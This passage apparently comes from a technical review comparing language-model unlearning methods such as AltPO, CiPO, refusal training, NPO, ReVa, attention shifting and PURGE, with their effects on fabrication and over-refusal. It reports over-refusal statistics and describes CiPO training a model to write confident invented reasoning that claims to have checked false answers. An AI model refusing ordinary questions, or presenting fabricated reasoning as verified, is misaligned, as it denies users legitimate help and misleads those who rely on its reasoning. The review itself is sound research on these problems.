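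A retain loss may also protect some subjects better than others. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) varied the size and content of the retain set for several suppression methods. With only 40 retained examples, accuracy fell noticeably on both neighbouring and general questions. Adding examples helped mainly with the kind of question the retain set contained.

AltPO also trains on several invented answers per question, so that the model doesn't settle on one falsehood. This need not lengthen training, because Mekala and colleagues made two passes over five answers where the baselines made ten passes over one. They varied the number of answers on the task of forgetting a tenth of TOFU's authors:

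| Invented answers per question | Forget quality | Model utility | Confidence in own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The starting model, which knew the answers, had a confidence of 0.99, so filtering out low-confidence answers might catch many fabricated ones. How well this works depends on how much the confidence scores of true and false answers overlap, which averages can't show.

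The lower HaluEval scores that Ye and colleagues report for AltPO apparently came from runs without the retain loss. An experiment could test whether that loss prevents spillover by using AltPO to unlearn a real person, with and without the loss, and counting fabrications. It might also help if the retain set included questions that the starting model declines, with its refusals as the target responses, because a retain set in which every question is answered has no examples of when to abstain.

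Making the invented answers agree with one another, as Ye and colleagues proposed, improved forgetting but did not protect other knowledge.

### Invented reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a forgotten fact can leak in the steps even if the final answer is false. *CiPO* deals with this by inventing the reasoning too:

1. The model writes a false answer to a question from the forget set.
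2. A second prompt presents the false answer as the true one. It tells the model to believe it, reason towards it and "show enough confidence".
3. The model trains on this invented reasoning and answer with the ordinary next-word loss for a few epochs, along with a retain loss.
4. In later rounds, the model answers the question again. Its current reply becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, and the invented reply stays the preferred half.

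Renewing the rejected reply lets training target whatever the model still leaks. With fixed replies, it forgot substantially less.

In one example, the question is the full name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The benchmark's true answer is Wei-Jun Chen, and the invented one is Shun-Lin Kao. The invented reasoning is written as if the model remembers Kao, confirms his birth date, and then double-checks by listing two of his supposed books. Training therefore rewards the model for claiming to have checked a false answer. A user who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would be more misled than by a false name alone.

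On questions about real public figures, *CiPO* lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forget set from 80% to 32%. Accuracy on retained questions rose from 79% to 81%, but those questions were also in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated subjects. The other tests, which covered mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and the prediction of Wikipedia text, did not measure fabrication, so it is unknown whether rewarding confident invented reasoning makes spillover worse.

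### Training the model to refuse

The simplest alternative is "I don't know" fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues describe the usual version, which pairs each question in the forget set with a refusal drawn at random from a list of 100 and minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_f).$$

This loss raises the probability of the refusal but doesn't directly lower the probability of the true answer. Refusal DPO does both by using the true answer as the rejected answer in each preference pair. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also uses 100 refusals as preferred answers, so that the model doesn't overfit to a single phrase.

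Even a varied list of refusals encourages over-refusal, because a refusal fits any question. "I don't know" works as a reply about Stephen King or Mary Shelley, whereas an invented biography of King makes little sense as a reply about Shelley. Training can therefore succeed on the forget set by making refusals more likely on all questions. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain losses did not prevent this. They added an answer preservation loss, which makes refusals less likely relative to correct answers on retained questions, much like refusal DPO with the labels reversed.

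The problem can be severe in reasoning models. In the *CiPO* experiment on public figures, three kinds of refusal training cut accuracy on retained questions from 79% to 50%, 39% and 10%. The least damaging kind, which trained the model to write a line of reasoning that ends in uncertainty, cut accuracy on retained questions from 78% to zero on a second model. *CiPO* attributes these losses to excessive refusals.

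Another of *CiPO*'s comparisons is less reliable. On the benchmark of fictitious authors, models trained to refuse scored zero in mathematics and about 23% on MMLU. The benchmark's public model scored nearly the same before any unlearning, and *CiPO* reports replacing it with a more capable one for that reason. The refusal runs may have started from the public model by mistake.

Refusal DPO can also be unstable, and it can still give confused or false replies even though it aims for "I don't know". In Mekala and colleagues' experiments, it lowered model utility from 0.62 to 0.52 when the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, although all its replies about them were sensible. When the task was to forget 10%, utility was 0.59, but the judge accepted only 65% of the replies. Some replies were nonsense, and others contradicted the question, for instance by changing a name.

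The other main weakness is that refusals can hide knowledge the model still has, as Gu and colleagues found. Their version of "I don't know" fine-tuning, which included answer preservation, also cut a measure of instruction-following on Zephyr-7B from 99.0% to 26.6%. Training took 211 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for RMU, which scrambles internal features.

Refusal training can prevent fabrication while the refusal holds, which may be enough for a product. But the developer can't claim that the model has forgotten the person. The HaluEval results were also mixed. In Ye and colleagues' tests, scores for refusal DPO rose on Llama 3 but fell on Mistral.

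### Giving the model no preferred answer

NPO drops the preferred answer, so it never rewards an invented one. The model often produces gibberish instead, though less often when the forget set is smaller. Mekala and colleagues' judge rated 20% of NPO's answers sensible when the model had to forget 10% of TOFU's fictional authors, 35% when it had to forget 5%, and 65% when it had to forget 1%. A request to forget one person may therefore produce less gibberish than these benchmarks suggest.

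Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace part of NPO's trouble to its reference model. NPO measures progress by how far an answer's probability has fallen since the start, whatever its starting level. It can therefore keep pushing down an answer that the model barely knew, and too little of its effort goes to answers that the model had memorised well. Their variant, SimNPO, removes the reference model and adjusts for length:

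$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Here $|y^-|$ is the number of tokens in the true answer $y^-$, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. Suppose two answers have the same length, and the model gives one a typical probability of 0.6 per token and the other 0.05. NPO initially gives both the same weight. With $\beta$ at 2.5 and $\gamma$ at 0, SimNPO gives the more probable answer about 390 times as much weight as the other.

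This should also limit the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training pushes down text that is already unlikely. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained model on TOFU, especially for well-memorised answers. Gu and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, which used Zephyr-7B and a model with 8 billion parameters (8B), gave conflicting results about its side effects:

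| Method | Zephyr-7B: follows instructions | Zephyr-7B: correct general answers | 8B model: follows instructions | 8B model: correct general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 99.0% | 1,591 | 100% | 1,720 |
| NPO | 0% | 53 | 76.4% | 519 |
| SimNPO | 95.4% | 1,332 | 0.8% | 39 |

SimNPO preserved far more than NPO on Zephyr and far less on the other model. Such large reversals suggest that the model and the training settings matter at least as much as the choice between the two losses. Neither method taught the 8-billion-parameter model to say it didn't know. It declined 5.9% of open questions about the target before unlearning, 0.2% after NPO and none after SimNPO.

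To avoid a preferred answer, Yuan and colleagues suggest making the model as uncertain as possible about each next word on the forget set. They wanted to prevent the hallucinations that a model may produce when training only pushes it away from the truth. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, however, the resulting model expressed uncertainty on only 3.6% of open questions, even though training had made its word probabilities less certain.

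### Steering the model towards "I don't know"

ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, first removes the knowledge and then trains the model to recognise the gap. It starts from a model that has already undergone RMU:

1. The researchers ask the model 20 questions that it can't answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, and instruct it to admit when it doesn't know.
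2. They record the model's internal features just before it replies. The average over the 20 questions gives a direction $r$ that represents not knowing.
3. They train one layer so that text about the forgotten subject produces features close to that direction.

The third step uses RMU's loss with $r$ in place of the random direction. A heavily weighted retain term keeps the features of ordinary text close to their original values. Training uses no written refusals and takes about six minutes.

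On Zephyr, ReVa lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.7% to 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. The model declined 60.9% of the open questions and still declined 45.4% after the follow-up asking whether it was really sure. With refusal fine-tuning instead, the same RMU model declined 63.4% at first but only 26.2% after the follow-up. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa after BLUR, a variant of RMU, the model still declined 63.0% of all questions after the follow-up.

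ReVa depends on removing the knowledge first. Without RMU, the model declined only 2.4% of the questions and kept its original accuracy.

The refusals also weaken under repeated questioning. In a longer test with reworded questions, the refusal rate fell as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 64.0% | 51.5% | 41.2% | 31.8% | 25.5% |

By the fifth round, the model was answering three-quarters of the questions. Since it had lost most of the knowledge, many of those answers were probably false, but Gu and colleagues did not count fabrications. Refusals can contain false statements too. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasure with refusal, uses a judge to mark separately whether a reply is a relevant refusal and whether it contains hallucination. Marking ReVa's replies the same way would make its results easier to interpret.

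Steering a model towards refusal could also make it refuse harmless questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that this happened when forgotten text was steered towards a refusal direction. That direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas ReVa's comes from unanswerable questions and may be less likely to affect harmless ones. The model gave 1,591 correct general answers before unlearning and 1,592 after ReVa, while refusal fine-tuning after RMU reduced the number to 1,512. ReVa's result is good evidence that it doesn't cause widespread over-refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model invents new answers to questions it already got wrong.

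### Shifting attention away from the facts

Tan and colleagues' method, attention shifting, changes how the model reads the forgotten text. When a language model processes a word, it draws on earlier words to different degrees. These attention weights add up to one. The method reduces the weight on words that carry the facts:

1. The researchers hide one token at a time and measure how this changes the model's certainty about the answer. Tokens that contribute most to its certainty count as fact-bearing.
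2. They take the starting model's attention weights, reduce those on fact-bearing tokens, and rescale the rest so that the total is still one.
3. They train small added modules, with about 12 million parameters, to reproduce the changed weights on the forget set.
4. On the retain set, the same training slightly increases attention to important words.

If $a_{ij}$ is the original attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the target weight in the second step is

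$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}(1-\lambda m_k)},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for fact-bearing tokens and 0 for others, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reduction. For example, suppose that the word "hairdresser" receives 0.6 of the attention and everything else 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the share for "hairdresser" falls to 0.06/0.46, or 0.13, and the rest rises to 0.87.

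The loss doesn't reward any particular reply, true or false. To test the method, Tan and colleagues made a Llama-2-7B model forget five TOFU authors. All the methods in the table below trained only added modules:

| Method | Overlap with true answers about the target | Change in accuracy, neighbours | Change in accuracy, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting | 0.16 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
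| NPO | 0.14 | −0.44 | −0.58 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.16 | −0.35 | −0.28 |

GPT-4 also checked each reply about the target for false but coherent statements. After attention shifting, it found none in replies to the original questions, and found them in 5% to 7% of replies to reworded or deliberately corrupted ones. Adding a retain loss to NPO, by contrast, increased the number of such statements. The attention-shifting result is the most direct evidence that any of these methods reduces fabrication about the target, but if GPT-4 checked 100 replies to the original questions, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

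A model can stop fabricating without admitting ignorance. When asked where the fictitious author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model replied "Nobody knows". This implies that the answer is unknown to everyone, not just to the model, but the benchmark gives it as Brussels. When asked about another author's birth, the model trailed off into garbled text. A judge looking only for coherent falsehoods would pass that reply, so researchers would have to count abstentions and gibberish separately.

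The method scored 0.17 on forget quality, compared with 0.58 for NPO. A low score is hard to avoid here because TOFU's retrained model usually guesses, so a model that doesn't guess will differ from it. Tan and colleagues argue that a short reply or a refusal is better than imitating those guesses.

They also acknowledge that the method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the facts in the model. Further training on the forgotten data could bring the facts back. The method works less well on messy web text, where it is harder to identify the words that carry facts, and it may work poorly for creative writing. Nobody has used the RWKU benchmark to test it on well-known people.

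### A reward for avoiding forbidden words

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) describes PURGE, which uses the reinforcement-learning method GRPO instead of preference pairs. GPT-4 first lists names and terms that describe the target, using the model's own answers as a guide. The researchers check the list by hand and keep 50 entries. The model then writes several replies to each question. A reply earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of the listed terms and 0 otherwise.

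GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the question is where Stephen King was born, and the list includes "Portland" and "Maine" but not "London":

| Reply | Reward | Score within the group |
|---|---|---|
| "Portland, Maine" | 0 | −1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | +0.58 |
| "London" | 1 | +0.58 |
| "Running running running" | 1 | +0.58 |

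PURGE gives the same reward for abstaining, inventing an answer or writing gibberish. A separate penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages gibberish, but it also favours whichever acceptable reply the model already found likely. The model will therefore probably learn to guess "London" if it already tends to guess, or to abstain if it already tends to abstain. Unlike counterfactual DPO, PURGE doesn't require an invented answer, but its reward is no higher for an honest one.

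Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on RWKU with Phi-3 Mini. These are the scores for questions about the target and its neighbours, and for the two general tests:

| Method | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.523 | 0.538 | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| DPO | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.256 | 0.357 |
| NPO | 0.257 | 0.457 | 0.417 | 0.339 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.479 | 0.544 | 0.435 | 0.352 |
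| PURGE | 0.422 | 0.525 | 0.423 | 0.327 |

PURGE lowered the target score by 10 points with little damage elsewhere. NPO removed far more of the target knowledge, but also lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by 8 points. On TriviaQA, every method except DPO produced a model that scored higher than the starting model.

In the DPO row, TriviaQA fell by almost 13 points even though the model had forgotten essentially nothing. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe DPO as training the model to prefer refusals, but this run almost certainly used RWKU's invented biographies. Its training set averaged about 616,000 tokens per target, just over twice NPO's 298,000, which is what pairs of full biographies would need. Phi-3's TriviaQA score started too low to fall much in Jin and colleagues' runs, but it started higher here.

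Zaradoukas and colleagues also prove a limit on PURGE's side effects. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unlearned and starting models is $D$, the average of any measure between 0 and 1 can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. They observed a divergence of about 0.05, which gives a limit of about 0.16 and would still allow 16 more fabrications per 100 questions. Their formula estimates the divergence one token at a time, so the limit for a whole reply may be looser.

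A better reward would score "I don't know" above a specific false answer. For example, the first could earn 1, the second 0 and the truth −1. Balbastre and colleagues saw blanket refusals when they rewarded refusing. To avoid this, training would also need questions about knowledge the model should keep, with correct answers to them earning more than refusals.

### Removing the fabrications afterwards

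A developer could also try to repair the model after unlearning. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning to stop code-writing models from recommending software packages that don't exist. Attackers can register such names and publish malicious code under them. The method has the model write code, then automatically identifies which package names are real. It rewards the real names, applies NPO to the invented ones, and keeps the rest of the text close to the model's earlier behaviour. It also keeps generating new prompts similar to those that caused errors.

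This cut the rate of invented packages by 88% on new versions of the prompts without lowering scores on standard coding tests. NPO can therefore reduce fabrication when the rejected text is fabricated.

Repairing an unlearned chatbot would be harder, because there is no complete registry of facts to check its answers against. The developer would also have to reward the chatbot for abstaining on questions about the forget target, since rewarding true answers about that person would undo the unlearning.

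### How the methods compare

The table below gives the most relevant result for each method. HaluEval is the closest measure of spillover, although it is unclear exactly what Ye and colleagues' version measured. Entries are labelled where only general accuracy is available. The results come from different models and tests, so the methods can't be ranked precisely.

| Method | Forgetting | Fabrication about the target | Spillover | Over-refusal |
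|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual DPO | RWKU target score 0.92 → 0.37 | Intended; rate not measured | HaluEval 0.71 → 0.45 | Not measured |
| AltPO | TOFU forget quality 0.74 | Intended; rate not measured | HaluEval 0.71 → 0.45, apparently without the retain loss | Not measured |
| CiPO | Target accuracy 80% → 32% | Intended; rate not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Refusal DPO | RWKU target score 0.92 → 0.45 | Not measured | HaluEval 0.71 → 0.92 on Llama 3, 0.82 → 0.72 on Mistral | Likely; rate not measured |
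| Refusal fine-tuning after RMU | Effective, mainly because of RMU | Not measured; declines 63%, then 26% after a follow-up | Not measured; correct general answers 1,591 → 1,512 | Not measured |
| NPO | RWKU target score 0.92 → 0.35 | Higher with a retain loss than without; often gibberish on TOFU | HaluEval 0.71 → 0.66 | Not measured |
| SimNPO | Hazardous-biology accuracy 71% → 28% | Not measured; declines 0% | Not measured; correct general answers 1,720 → 39 on one model, 1,591 → 1,332 on another | Not measured |
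| ReVa | Hazardous-biology accuracy 65% → 31% | Not measured; declines 61%, then 45% after a follow-up | Not measured; correct general answers 1,591 → 1,592 | Not measured |
| Attention shifting | Overlap with true answers 0.16 | 0%, or 5–7% when reworded or corrupted | Not measured; general accuracy down 3 points | Not measured |
| PURGE | RWKU target score 0.52 → 0.42 | Not measured | Not measured; TriviaQA 0.38 → 0.42 | Not measured |
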